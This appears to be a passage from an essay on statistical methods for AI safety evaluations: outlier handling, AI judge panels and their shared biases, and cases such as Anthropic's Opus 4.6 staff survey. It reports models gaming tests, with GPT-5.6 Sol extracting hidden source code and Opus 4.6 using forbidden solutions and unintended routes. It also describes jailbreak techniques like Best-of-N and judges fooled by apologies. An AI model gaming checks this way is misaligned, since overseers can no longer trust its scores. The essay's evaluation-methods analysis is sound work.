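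The mean of 1.6 percent is still a rough estimate. With one bad run observed in ten, the long-run share of bad runs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 45 percent, which puts the overall rate between 1.1 and 3.4 percent.

The trimmed mean falls between the two. Liu and Roberts prove that it reliably recovers the usual value if the share trimmed at each end is larger than the share of failures. In their own experiments they trimmed 10 percent while 20 percent of the results were failures, so the proof did not apply. The example is at the limit of this condition, with 10 percent trimmed and 10 percent bad. If every run has a one-in-ten chance of using the bad configuration, about a quarter of ten-run tests will include two or more bad runs. With two bad runs, the trimmed mean drops one and keeps the other. The result then rises to about 1.8 percent, and the decision switches from release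 to hold even though the model is the same.

If a developer adds runs but keeps the number of groups fixed, the median-of-means estimate changes even though the model hasn't. The estimate was about 1.1 percent for ten runs in five pairs, because the bad run affected only one pair. With 100 runs in five groups of 20, each group would contain about two bad runs, and the median of the group averages would be near 1.6 percent.

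The choice matters less when a tester only wants to rank models. If V and q are the same for every model, the mean and the median put them in the same order, as Liu and Roberts point out for their simulations. But a release decision compares one model with a fixed limit. Rankings can also reverse when the failures differ between models. For example, one model might have a usual rate of 1.0 percent but jump to 6 percent in a tenth of its runs, while another stays at 1.2 percent. The first looks safer by the median (1.0 against 1.2) but more dangerous by the mean (1.5 against 1.2).

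### Yes-or-no results

These methods work much worse on individual responses, which a judge has marked either safe or unsafe, than on the rates from whole runs discussed so far.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses and 10 of them are severe failures, such as working instructions for a weapon. If each failure is scored 1 and every other response 0, the mean is 1 percent. The median is zero, and would still be zero with 499 failures. Trimming 1 percent from each end removes ten zeros and all ten failures, so the trimmed mean is also zero. Winsorizing by 1 percent turns the ten failures into zeros. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is zero too, because more than half of the responses equal the median, so the filter flags every response that differs from the median and removes all ten failures.

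Median of means does better here if the groups are large. Five groups of 200 responses would contain about two failures each, so the estimate would be near 1 percent. With more than 20 groups, fewer than half can contain any of the ten failures, so the estimate is zero again.

The same problem arises when a tester merges repeated responses to one prompt by their median, as Inspect allows. Suppose a model answers each prompt harmfully 10 percent of the time. With five answers per prompt, the median counts as harmful only if at least three of the five are. This happens for 0.9 percent of prompts, so the model would pass a limit of 1.5 percent despite its true rate of 10 percent.

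Harmful-response rates are usually near zero and can't go below it, so extreme results are nearly always high. In the example, trimming equal shares from both ends removed a 0.8 from the low end and a 6.4 from the high end. Trimming data with this shape lowers the estimate, which risks clearing an unsafe model for release.

### A normal median with a large tail

A forecasting experiment shows how much a median can leave out. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models the early part of 100 simulated epidemics, in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought them down, and asked them to predict case numbers up to 210 steps ahead. One comparison was between the base version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B, which has only learned to continue text, and the version Meta had trained further to follow instructions.

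At 210 steps, the instruction-trained version's error was more than ten times the base model's on 41 percent of the epidemics. Its median error was only 1.19 times the base model's, which looks like a slight decline. The 10 percent trimmed mean of its errors was 360 times the base model's, and the ratio of the ordinary means had 18 digits. Merrill and colleagues write that the median "collapses the upper-tail signal". They use the trimmed mean as their headline figure instead of the ordinary mean, because a handful of wild forecasts made the ordinary mean too large to have any physical meaning.

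The larger 405B model had errors over ten times larger in 63 percent of epidemics, and its median error was 34 times that of the base model. The median rose sharply only where most cases had large errors. The trimmed mean reflected these errors earlier because they made up far more than the 10 percent of cases it removes. It would have hidden much of the problem if only 5 percent of cases had been affected.

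Merrill and colleagues also ran a control in which the numbers grew steadily, without an exponential rise or a crash. The mean, trimmed mean and median of the 70B model's errors gave similar ratios (1.16, 1.20 and 1.21), and no series had errors ten times larger. Testers can therefore compare several summaries as a quick check. If the summaries agree, it matters little which one is reported, while a wide gap is a reason to look at the individual results. The experiment measured forecasting errors rather than harmful behavior, but the summaries work the same way on both.

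Trimming works well in evaluations of a model's usual performance. In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tested ten models on questions about images and videos, using 61 wordings of the instructions. They reported a 10 percent trimmed mean, which drops the six best and six worst wordings, because developers often report results for carefully chosen prompts and trimming reduces the effect of a lucky wording. One wording told the model to act as a careless student who overlooks details. Dropping the result of such an instruction is sensible when measuring how well the model usually answers questions. In a safety test, however, trimming would drop the six worst wordings, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

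### When the median itself is unstable

Bernstein criticizes the median for a different reason. He helps run a project that measures the speed of cryptographic software. Timings can be distorted when the computer stops to handle a network packet, so the project reported medians and quartiles (the values a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the sorted results) from the start. These robust statistics seemed to work well until more of the programs began to use trial and error.

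His simplest illustration is the number of coin flips needed to get heads. It takes one flip half the time and two or more the other half, so the true median lies on the boundary between 1 and 2. In a large sample the median will almost always be 1 or 2, with nearly equal chances, and a tiny amount of contamination can change it from one to the other. The median absolute deviation (MAD) has the same weakness. The usual proofs that the median is robust assume data without jumps like the one from 1 to 2.

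One of the real programs generates encryption keys by making random attempts until one works, which takes two attempts or fewer about 49.4 percent of the time. The median running time therefore falls next to the jump between two attempts and three. Even with 10,000 timings, the measured median could easily be either 270 million or 320 million processor cycles.

Safety results can jump in the same way. Suppose each of a developer's ten runs is equally likely to use a serving configuration with a rate of 1.1 percent or one with a rate of 6.4 percent. The median will be 1.1 percent about 38 percent of the time, 6.4 percent equally often, and 3.75 percent otherwise. The mean will also vary around the true overall rate of 3.75 percent, but in steps of about half a percentage point.

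Bernstein proposes "stabilized quartiles" rather than a return to the mean. These replace each quartile with the average of the quarter of the sorted data centered on it, so the middle one averages the values from three-eighths to five-eighths of the way through. This lowers the breakdown point of the middle value from one-half to three-eighths, and that of the outer two from one-quarter to one-eighth. In return, the three figures no longer jump between clusters of results, and together they show whether the data are skewed. The problem they solve is uncommon in his data. On one computer with about 2.5 million sets of timings, the middle stabilized quartile differed from the median by more than 1 percent in only about 5,900 sets.

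For the ten safety runs, the stabilized quartiles are 0.97, 1.10 and 1.23 percent. They are evenly spaced and unaffected by the 6.4 percent run, because the highest of the three averages leaves out the top eighth of the data, and one run in ten falls within that eighth. Leaving out such results is the purpose when timing software, but Hampel's advice from 1973 fits a safety test better. Instead of throwing stray results away, he recommended "setting them aside and treating them separately", and he wanted computer programs to report them alongside the summary. The developer would then report a rate of 1.1 percent in nine runs and 6.4 percent in one, with the cause still unknown.

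## Does a panel of AI judges give a more reliable score?

A faulty judge may have caused the 6.4 percent run. A developer could guard against this by having several AI models score every response, so that the others can outvote a faulty one. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the judges make different mistakes.

### How AI judges go wrong

An AI judge reads the prompt, the tested model's response and written instructions on what counts as harmful. It replies with a label or a number, which the testing software extracts. Some judges are general chatbots, and others, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are trained only to recognize harmful text. Developers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones on a fixed set of responses, and they usually find high agreement.

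*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a harder check, using the responses that jailbreaks produce. These can be garbled or evasive, unlike the text developers normally use to test a judge. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods, using 100 harmful requests. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the responses, and people then labeled 6,642 of the ones it had scored as harmful. They found only 1,437 of these, or 22 percent, to be harmful. The researchers also tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labeled responses, half of which were harmful. On average, those judges did only slightly better than chance.

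AI judges are generally not as bad as this audit suggests, because people labeled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, which left out the easy cases, mostly plain refusals. For the same reason, the audit can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed.

Some attacks make a judge's false alarms much more common. Best-of-N makes small random changes to the characters in a request, collects up to 10,000 responses, and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten false alarms, and the tested model will look vulnerable even if it never complied.

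Judges can also be too lenient. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether an apology makes harmful text look safer. One example pairs a model's tweets promoting the chemtrails conspiracy theory with a copy that first apologizes and says a chatbot cannot respond to the request, then gives the same tweets. A judge should rate the two versions as equally safe. Across such pairs, GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy nearly every time, with a net preference (wins minus losses) of up to 98 percent. Nine of the eleven judges had a net preference for the apology of at least 39 percent.

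The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, where judges compared responses from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points. The order in which the judge read the two responses had a larger effect, of up to 29 points. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But the judges that agreed best with people did not always resist such tricks, so the usual check against human verdicts can miss the problem.

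Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried panels. Panels with carefully chosen members agreed better with people and were less sensitive to superficial wording, but even the best panel was still somewhat sensitive to it. Most judges on a panel picked at random from these eleven would probably favor apologies.

### Replacing the average

The simplest panel averages its judges' scores. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, work out what happens to that average when judges sometimes fail badly. They apply Huber's contamination model to each judge. Suppose judge i is right on average except in a share αᵢ of cases, where its average score is μᵢ instead of the true score y. With N judges, the expected error of the panel's average is:

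expected error = ( α₁ × (μ₁ − y) + … + α_N × (μ_N − y) ) ÷ N

For example, three judges rate harm from 0 to 4, and a response deserves a 4. In 30 percent of runs, one judge returns text that the software can't read and records as 0. The panel's score is then too low by 0.4 points on average (0.3 × 4 ÷ 3), and repeating the test won't change that. If every judge fails this way 30 percent of the time, the score is too low by 1.2 points on average, however many judges there are.

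Acharya and colleagues conclude that a panel's average score can be wrong by any amount, however large the panel, but their proof assumes that scores have no upper limit. On a scale from 0 to 4, one bad judge among twenty can shift the average by at most 0.2 points.

On average, 13 judges gave unreadable answers for 0.6 percent of the responses in one dataset and 3.4 percent in another, where the smallest judge failed on 33 percent. Recording an unreadable answer as zero is especially risky in a safety test, because zero usually means harmless.

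RoPoLL, their proposed method, replaces the average with the geometric median. It is meant for judges that rate several qualities at once, so that each judge's scores form a point in space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. Suppose four judges rate two qualities from 0 to 5. Three of them give 2.5 and 2.5, and the fourth gives 0 and 5. The calculation goes as follows:

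1. Start from the ordinary average, which is 1.88 and 3.13.
2. Weight each judge by one divided by its distance from this estimate. The fourth judge is three times as far away as the others, so it gets a third of their weight.
3. Average again with these weights, which gives 2.25 and 2.75.
4. Repeat with new distances. The next estimate is 2.41 and 2.59, and later ones approach 2.5 and 2.5.

When each judge gives only one number, such as a harmfulness score, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median. RoPoLL therefore offers something new only if the judges rate several things separately.

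Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three judges on ratings of helpfulness and similar qualities, not safety. They replaced up to half of the judges' scores with artificial faulty ones and measured how far each panel's result was from the reference ratings. The benefit of using a median instead of the average depended on the type of fault. When the faulty scores were far outside the rating scale, the average's error was up to 540 times that of the geometric median. The ordinary median did about as well as the geometric median. But a simple check for impossible scores would also catch those faults.

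A more informative test used faulty scores that put each quality at random at the top or bottom of the scale. Each score was possible on its own, but the combination was unusual. With 30 percent of scores faulty, the geometric median's error was about 19 percent lower than the average's for one panel, and the ordinary median also had a larger error than the geometric median. The methods differed little when the faulty scores were all zeros or mirror images of the truth. The average was slightly better when the added errors were small and had no consistent direction. With no added faults, using the geometric median instead of the average raised the error by at most 6.4 percent, and typically by about 1 percent.

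In a simulation with 30 percent faulty scores, Acharya and colleagues found that the trimmed mean did worse than the geometric median. But they trimmed only half that share, so some faulty scores stayed in, and the result is weak evidence about a trimmed mean with enough trimming. In a panel of three judges that each give a single score, both methods give the ordinary median, because dropping the highest and lowest scores leaves only the middle one.

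### Two panels of five

*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) uses a trimmed panel to check whether orders for synthetic DNA could help a customer make a toxin. Five models from five companies each read a public description of the protein that the DNA encodes and rate its hazard from 0 to 1. The panel drops the highest and lowest ratings and averages the other three. If a model gives no usable answer, the software records a neutral 0.5 instead of 0.

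Hasan ran ten tests, each on a biological family of toxins absent from the system's training and calibration data. On its own, the panel flagged every toxin and wrongly flagged an average of 1.75 percent of the harmless proteins. The tests contained only 138 toxins in all, and the judges' instructions included a few toxins from the same database as examples, which may have helped the panel.

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used a median instead. Five open models scored 2,849 answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm, again from 0 to 1. An answer counted as critical if the median score for any kind of harm reached 0.4. Of the answers to questions about clinical cases, 13.4 percent were critical.

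The five judges had strong and different scoring tendencies. Gemma 3 27B scored social harms, such as stereotyping, at about twice the panel's average, while Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored factual errors at 0.4 times the average. Using the median kept either judge from deciding a verdict alone, but no doctors labeled the answers, so it is unknown whether the median was more accurate than a single judge. Ministral 14B, which had also written all the answers, was the most lenient judge overall, and its score equaled the median more often than any other judge's.

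Hasan did not compare trimming with other ways of combining the scores. The following invented scores show how the two rules differ when only some judges detect a danger.

| Scores from five judges | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.4, none of the three summaries flags the response when only one judge gives it a high score. When two judges do, the trimmed mean just reaches the threshold because trimming removes only one of the high scores. The median is still unaffected by either score, so it stays below the threshold.

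The threshold matters as much as the summary. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa fixed theirs at 0.4, although they told the judges in their instructions that scores up to 0.5 were acceptable. Hasan set the threshold from toxins with known labels, aiming to miss no more than 5 percent. If trimming lowers the scores of real toxins, a threshold set this way will usually fall too. But this helps only if new orders resemble the labeled ones. For unfamiliar families, Hasan's estimated upper limit on the expected miss rate rises from 5 percent to between 24 and 49 percent.

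### Three judges vote

The median of five scores is at least 0.4 exactly when three or more judges give at least 0.4, so No-Harm-Jury's rule is a majority vote on each kind of harm. A developer could instead flag a response when any judge gives at least 0.4, or only when all five do.

Suppose three judges each miss 10 percent of harmful responses and wrongly flag 10 percent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three miss a harmful response is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. The chance that at least one of them flags a safe response is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 27.1 percent. The majority is wrong when at least two judges are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent.

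The last column of the table shows the results of applying each rule to 1,000 responses, of which 11 are harmful. This uses the 1.1 percent rate from the ten-run example.

| Rule | Harmful responses missed | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Total flagged out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 10% | 10% | 109 |
| Any judge objects | 0.1% | 27.1% | 279 |
| Majority objects | 2.8% | 2.8% | 38 |
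| All three object | 27.1% | 0.1% | 9 |

No rule is best for every purpose. Flagging on any vote suits a developer who wants to find nearly every harmful response and has people to check the flags. But the share of responses it flags is far higher than the harmful-response rate, because 268 of the 279 flagged responses are safe.

Even the majority vote gives 3.8 percent, far above the limit of 1.5, although the true rate is within it. Safe responses are so much more common than harmful ones that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more false flags than there are harmful responses. Requiring all three votes gives 0.9 percent, which is close to the true rate only because the misses and false flags happen to nearly cancel. If the true rate were 5 percent, the same rule would give 3.7. The developer therefore has to correct for the judges' errors before comparing the result with the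 limit.

### When judges share their mistakes

The calculation above assumes that the judges make mistakes independently. The median also protects the score only if most of the judges assess the response soundly, so it fails when the same feature misleads too many of them.

Judges' scores are clearly correlated. For pairs of judges in No-Harm-Jury, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.53. Acharya and colleagues found averages of 0.49 to 0.71, depending on the dataset. These figures don't directly measure shared mistakes, because two perfect judges would also agree with each other. Acharya and colleagues came closer by recording whether each judge's scores were near the reference ratings for each response. The average correlation between judges on this measure was 0.45 to 0.53, so when one judge was far off, others often were too. (On one of the two datasets, the reference ratings came from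 GPT-4 rather than from people.)

Correlated errors limit how much extra judges can add, just as they limit how much reworded prompts add to a test. By the same formula, N judges whose errors have a correlation of γ are equivalent to only N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × γ) independent judges.

With γ at 0.5, three judges count as 1.5 independent judges, ten count as 1.8, and no panel can count as more than two. In experiments by Acharya and colleagues, error fell as panels grew to three judges, but adding a fourth made little difference.

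Correlation has a larger effect on voting. Suppose the three judges in the voting example give the same verdict, right or wrong, on half of the responses, and make independent mistakes on the rest. Each judge still misses 10 percent of harmful responses, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.5. Flagging on any vote now misses 5.1 percent of harmful responses instead of 0.1 percent, and majority voting misses 6.4 percent instead of 2.8. Adding judges can't bring either figure below 5 percent, because shared mistakes alone account for 5 percent. The correlation of 0.5 comes from ratings of helpfulness and may be different for harmful responses.

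Choosing judges from different companies, as Hasan did, is sensible but may not remove a bias that the judges share. The nine judges that favored apologies in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test came from four model families: Llama, Mistral, Claude and GPT-4. The two exceptions, one nearly neutral and one that penalized apologies, both came from Cohere, where Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant work.

Another approach is to model the shared causes. *From Many Voices to One* proposes CARE, a method that treats judges' scores as the result of several hidden factors. One is the true quality of the response, and the others are distractions, such as length, that can affect many judges at once. If judges agree more than true quality would explain, CARE attributes the excess to a distraction instead of counting it as evidence. A tester can also add simple programmed checks as further judges. The method reduced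 the error of the combined score by up to 25.15 percent on public benchmarks.

That is a useful gain, but this kind of model works only if the judges respond differently to quality and to the distraction. If an apology raised every judge's safety rating just as a real refusal does, the developer could not tell the two apart from the scores alone and would need outside evidence, such as human labels or a test like Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's that adds an apology and changes nothing else.

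### When the lone dissenter is the expert

A majority vote works best when the judges are about equally good. Suppose the harmful responses contain working routes to a dangerous chemical, and only one of the three judges has the chemistry knowledge to recognize them reliably. That judge misses 10 percent of the harmful responses, and each of the others misses 90 percent. If the judges make mistakes independently, the majority vote misses 83 percent, far more than the best judge would alone.

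No-Harm-Jury may contain a case like this. Nemotron 30B scored privacy harms at 2.33 times the panel's average, but privacy led to only one critical verdict among all 2,849 answers, because one judge can't move a median of five. It is unclear whether Nemotron found real privacy harms that the other judges missed or raised false alarms. It also scored factual errors higher than the other judges did, and questions from medical exams seldom raise privacy problems. A judge that often objects is not necessarily an expert, and a developer can find out whether it is one only by testing it on labeled cases from that field.

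When only one judge objects, the developer could send the response to a person instead of letting the majority decide. Whether this is worth the reviewer's time depends on which judge objected. In the earlier example, 11 of the 1,000 responses are harmful and the judges make mistakes independently. If all three judges are equally good, about 240 responses will have exactly one objection, and only about one in 800 such responses will be harmful. The majority is then nearly always right, so reviewing every one of these responses would waste a lot of time.

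In the chemistry example, if each judge still wrongly flags 10 percent of safe responses, the expert will be the only judge to flag about 88 responses. About eight of those will be harmful, out of 11 harmful responses in the whole test. Reviewing 88 responses to find eight harmful ones is well worth doing before a release. So a developer should decide before the test which judge is the expert on which danger, and have a person review the responses that only that judge flags.

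The reviewer also needs the right expertise. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, hired workers labeled 4,272 of the responses, and the researchers checked 90 of those labels and agreed with 95 percent on whether the response was harmful. But the workers were judging whether the model had tried to comply, and a response could count as harmful even if its instructions would never work. A reviewer would need to be a chemist to judge whether a synthesis route would work.

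Human review of disagreements can't catch the mistakes that all the judges share, because those produce no disagreement. In the voting example with correlated judges, all three pass about 5 percent of the harmful responses. To find these, people would have to check a random sample of the responses that every judge passed. In the example, only about one in 1,450 of those responses is harmful, so a reviewer who read a few hundred would probably find none. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not label responses that StrongREJECT had passed, because nearly all of them would have been obvious refusals or irrelevant text.

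## How can one tell a faulty result from a real danger?

The developer in the ten-run example still doesn't know whether a faulty judge or a bad serving configuration caused the 6.4 percent run. An outlier filter would drop the run in either case, so someone has to investigate the cause.

### Where to look first

A sensible inquiry starts with the checks that are cheap and leave the evidence intact:

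1. Check the test equipment and the judge. Confirm that every prompt got a response and that the software could read every verdict, and note which versions of the model, judge and serving software the run used.
2. Read the transcripts, the full records of the prompts and the model's responses.
3. Repeat the run under exactly the same conditions.
4. Change one condition at a time.
5. Look for a cause that accounts for the ordinary runs as well as the extreme one.

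If the developer saved the responses, it can test the judge without running the model again. Suppose the judge's supplier updated it just before the tenth run. The developer can give both versions of the judge the responses from the tenth run and from an ordinary run. If the update caused the tenth run's unusual rate, the old version should find similar rates in both runs, but if the responses were more dangerous, both versions should find a higher rate in the tenth run.

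| Responses from | Judge version | Rate if the judge is at fault | Rate if the serving configuration is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | Old | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary run | New | About 6% | 1.1% |
| Tenth run | Old | About 1% | 6.4% |
| Tenth run | New | 6.4% | 6.4% |

This test needs the old version of the judge, which the supplier may have withdrawn. A precaution that doesn't depend on the supplier is to add 100 refusals with known labels to every run. The broken judge in the example wrongly flagged about 5 percent of refusals, so it would almost certainly flag at least one of the 100.

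One person can read the 64 flagged responses in an afternoon, and a judge's mistakes are often obvious to a reader. The reader should also get some responses that the judge passed, with the verdict and run hidden for every response. Reading only the flagged responses can lower the count of harmful responses but cannot raise it.

Transcripts of agent tasks are much longer, and developers have begun to use AI models to read them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a trial in which Claude read transcripts from tests of AI research skills. It found grading failures, invalid submissions and cases where the tested model had broken the rules of a task. Anthropic believes that these flaws don't change its overall assessment of the model, partly because it runs each test 30 times and usually reports the highest score. Taking the highest score corrects for faults that lower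 scores, as long as at least one run is sound. But if the grader wrongly passes a single run, that run can become the reported score. In a capability test, this error makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is safer than making it look less dangerous.

### When the result doesn't come back

Suppose the cause is still unclear, so the developer repeats the run 20 times and gets about 1.1 percent every time. It is tempting to conclude that the 6.4 percent was a fluke. If a fault appears at random in a share f of runs, then:

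chance that n reruns all miss the fault = (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 1 percent of runs, there is an 82 percent chance (0.99²⁰) that 20 reruns will all miss it. If the developer initially thought a real fault of this kind and a one-time error by the judge were equally likely, 20 clean reruns should lower its estimate for the real fault only from 50 to 45 percent. The same reruns are much stronger evidence against a fault that appears in 10 percent of runs, because they would all miss it only 12 percent of the time.

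Blind reruns are inefficient because the fault appears only by chance. If the developer recorded the tenth run's settings, it can restore them and run 1,000 prompts once. If the configuration was the cause, that run should again produce about 64 harmful responses. Reruns on the usual configuration would not test this explanation, even if they all came back clean.

Suppose the high rate returns, and the tenth run differed from the others in its inference engine, its numerical precision and the way the server grouped requests. The developer can start from the bad configuration and reset one of these at a time to see which change removes the problem. It should also start from the usual configuration and introduce each change separately. Some faults appear only when two of the changes are combined. Resetting either one removes such a fault, but a tester who only introduced changes one at a time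 from the usual configuration would never see it and would wrongly rule out all three.

A proposed cause is still a guess if it explains only the tenth run, so it should also predict something that the developer hasn't looked at yet. If the judge's update caused that run's result, every run scored after the update should contain wrongly flagged refusals. The judge should also stop flagging those refusals when the developer rewords them so that they no longer repeat the request.

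### The Claude Opus 4.6 staff survey

The extreme results can also be people's opinions. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Its policy treats this ability as a danger threshold, because a model that automates AI research could speed up progress so much that the company's ways of assessing risk no longer work. Anthropic's automated tests were meant to show that a model was below the threshold, but Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of them, so the decision rested mainly on a staff survey.

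Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether three months of work on the software and tools around the model would more likely than not make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify their views, and afterwards reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement.

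Anthropic asked the five again because several had given answers that seemed to contradict each other. Some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, and some said it had barely raised their own productivity. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would mean a model had crossed the threshold, but it expected such a model to get many, across most areas of the company's research.

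The zero wasn't quite right, because one of the five never directly answered the question again, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its risk report.

METR also objected that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, and that staff may feel more pressure to answer reassuringly in a conversation than on a form. It rated this a minor issue. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, but nothing in them suggested strong pressure. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was more suspicious and wondered whether the five had in effect learned how important it was not to say yes.

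METR considered the answer options a bigger problem. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so fifteen people who each put the chance at 40 percent would have produced the same result as fifteen who put it at 1 percent. thezvi points out that even a 10 percent chance means nobody has ruled the ability out. The wording may also have influenced people, since the survey's most important question was in a table introduced as covering capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

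METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it relied on its own tests of the model, and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. It would probably have disagreed based on the published evidence alone.

### Checking one side only

Rechecking only the "yes" answers in a survey can make the final count too low. Suppose 4 of 16 respondents believe that a model could replace a researcher, but a quarter of respondents misread the question and give the opposite answer. On average, three of the four believers say yes, and so do three of the other twelve, for a total of six. A perfect follow-up with those six removes the three mistaken answers but misses the believer who mistakenly said no, so the count is three. A follow-up with all 16 gives the correct count of four.

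Three is closer to four than six is, so Anthropic's follow-up may well have improved its estimate. But one-sided checking can only lower the count. If the checking is accurate, the remaining yes answers give only a lower bound on the true number, and a developer needs an upper bound to rule out a danger.

Anthropic could have asked all 16 people the same clarifying question, through an interviewer who didn't know their first answers, and published the counts before and after. That would have taken only 11 more conversations. Contacting just five of those 11 people would have been less reliable, because if two of the 11 would have changed their answer to yes, a random five would have missed both 27 percent of the time.

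Alternatively, Anthropic could have followed up on every contradictory answer, whichever conclusion it supported. Respondents estimated their productivity gains from the model at 30 to 700 percent. Some had seen it finish a week's worth of entry-level work in less than a day, with some human help. Anyone who reported gains like these and also answered "unlikely" should have received the same follow-up as the five.

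Uneven checking also makes surveys hard to compare. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. One of 18 people thought that it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance within three months. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying dialogue would lower these numbers but didn't hold one this time. The first answers for the two models were almost the same, at five of 16 for Opus 4.6 and five of 18 for Mythos Preview. The difference in follow-up could therefore account for the entire rise from the published zero for Opus 4.6 to the five for Mythos Preview.

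METR used a written rule to remove doubtful answers from its May 2026 survey on how much technical workers gain from AI tools. It gave respondents points for contradictions and signs of carelessness, and removed anyone with more than five. Claiming longer experience with AI agents than with language-model tools in general added three points, and giving the same figure for every work activity added two. The rule removed 10 of 359 respondents, or 3 percent. METR reports that most of its main findings would hold with a different cutoff, but that the median answer about working speed might change.

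The rule wasn't perfectly even-handed. Respondents got points for saying the value they gained from AI had fallen over time, but none for saying it had risen. METR also looked closely at only the highest answers, from seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect published work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains. It reported these doubts next to the results and didn't remove anyone because of them. No release decision depended on this survey, which makes an even-handed rule easier to keep.

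### A speedup of 427 times

Anthropic took a different view of another extreme result for Opus 4.6. In one test, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on a chip. With Anthropic's standard harness, its best speedup was 190 times, just short of the 200 that Anthropic estimates would take a human expert about 8 hours. With an experimental harness (Anthropic calls it a scaffold), its best was 427 times, above the 300 that Anthropic estimates would take an expert about 40 hours.

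Anthropic concluded that its usual tools had limited the model's performance. No summary of the standard runs could have revealed this, because none of them used the harness that brought out the ability. For the same reason, a rerun of the standard setup that fell short of 427 would not have been evidence against the result.

A high score still needs checking. Claude's review of the transcripts found that Opus 4.6 had used explicitly forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test. In its account of the 427-times result, Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checked the winning program for the same problem. If the program was legitimate, that one result is enough to show the ability.

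The speedup also matters for the staff survey. Anthropic had asked what the model could do after improvements to its tools, and the experimental harness more than doubled the model's performance on one task. thezvi hoped that everyone who gave an opinion had known about the harness. Anthropic called its conclusion that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". As a precaution, it prepared the kind of report on sabotage risk that its policy requires for models above the threshold.

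### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Finding the cause of a strange result doesn't always settle how to count it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

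METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Attempts with cheating count as | Time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
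| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the attempts in which a model cheated is not a neutral choice. Suppose a model solves two of ten long tasks honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the tester drops the six attempts. Dropping them means assuming that the model would have solved half of those six tasks without cheating, and nobody knows whether that is true.

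For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping the attempts in which it cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Counting those attempts as failures keeps the long tasks in the calculation but probably makes the model look less capable than it is, because it might have solved some of them without cheating.

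METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

A more direct remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. A March 2026 correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports one such rerun. Anthropic had improved its detection of cheating and found 11 answers that Opus 4.6, working as a team of agents, had reached by unintended routes on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. After Anthropic removed the leaks and reran the 11 problems, the model still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. For the single-agent version of the test, Anthropic marked three suspect answers wrong without a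 rerun.

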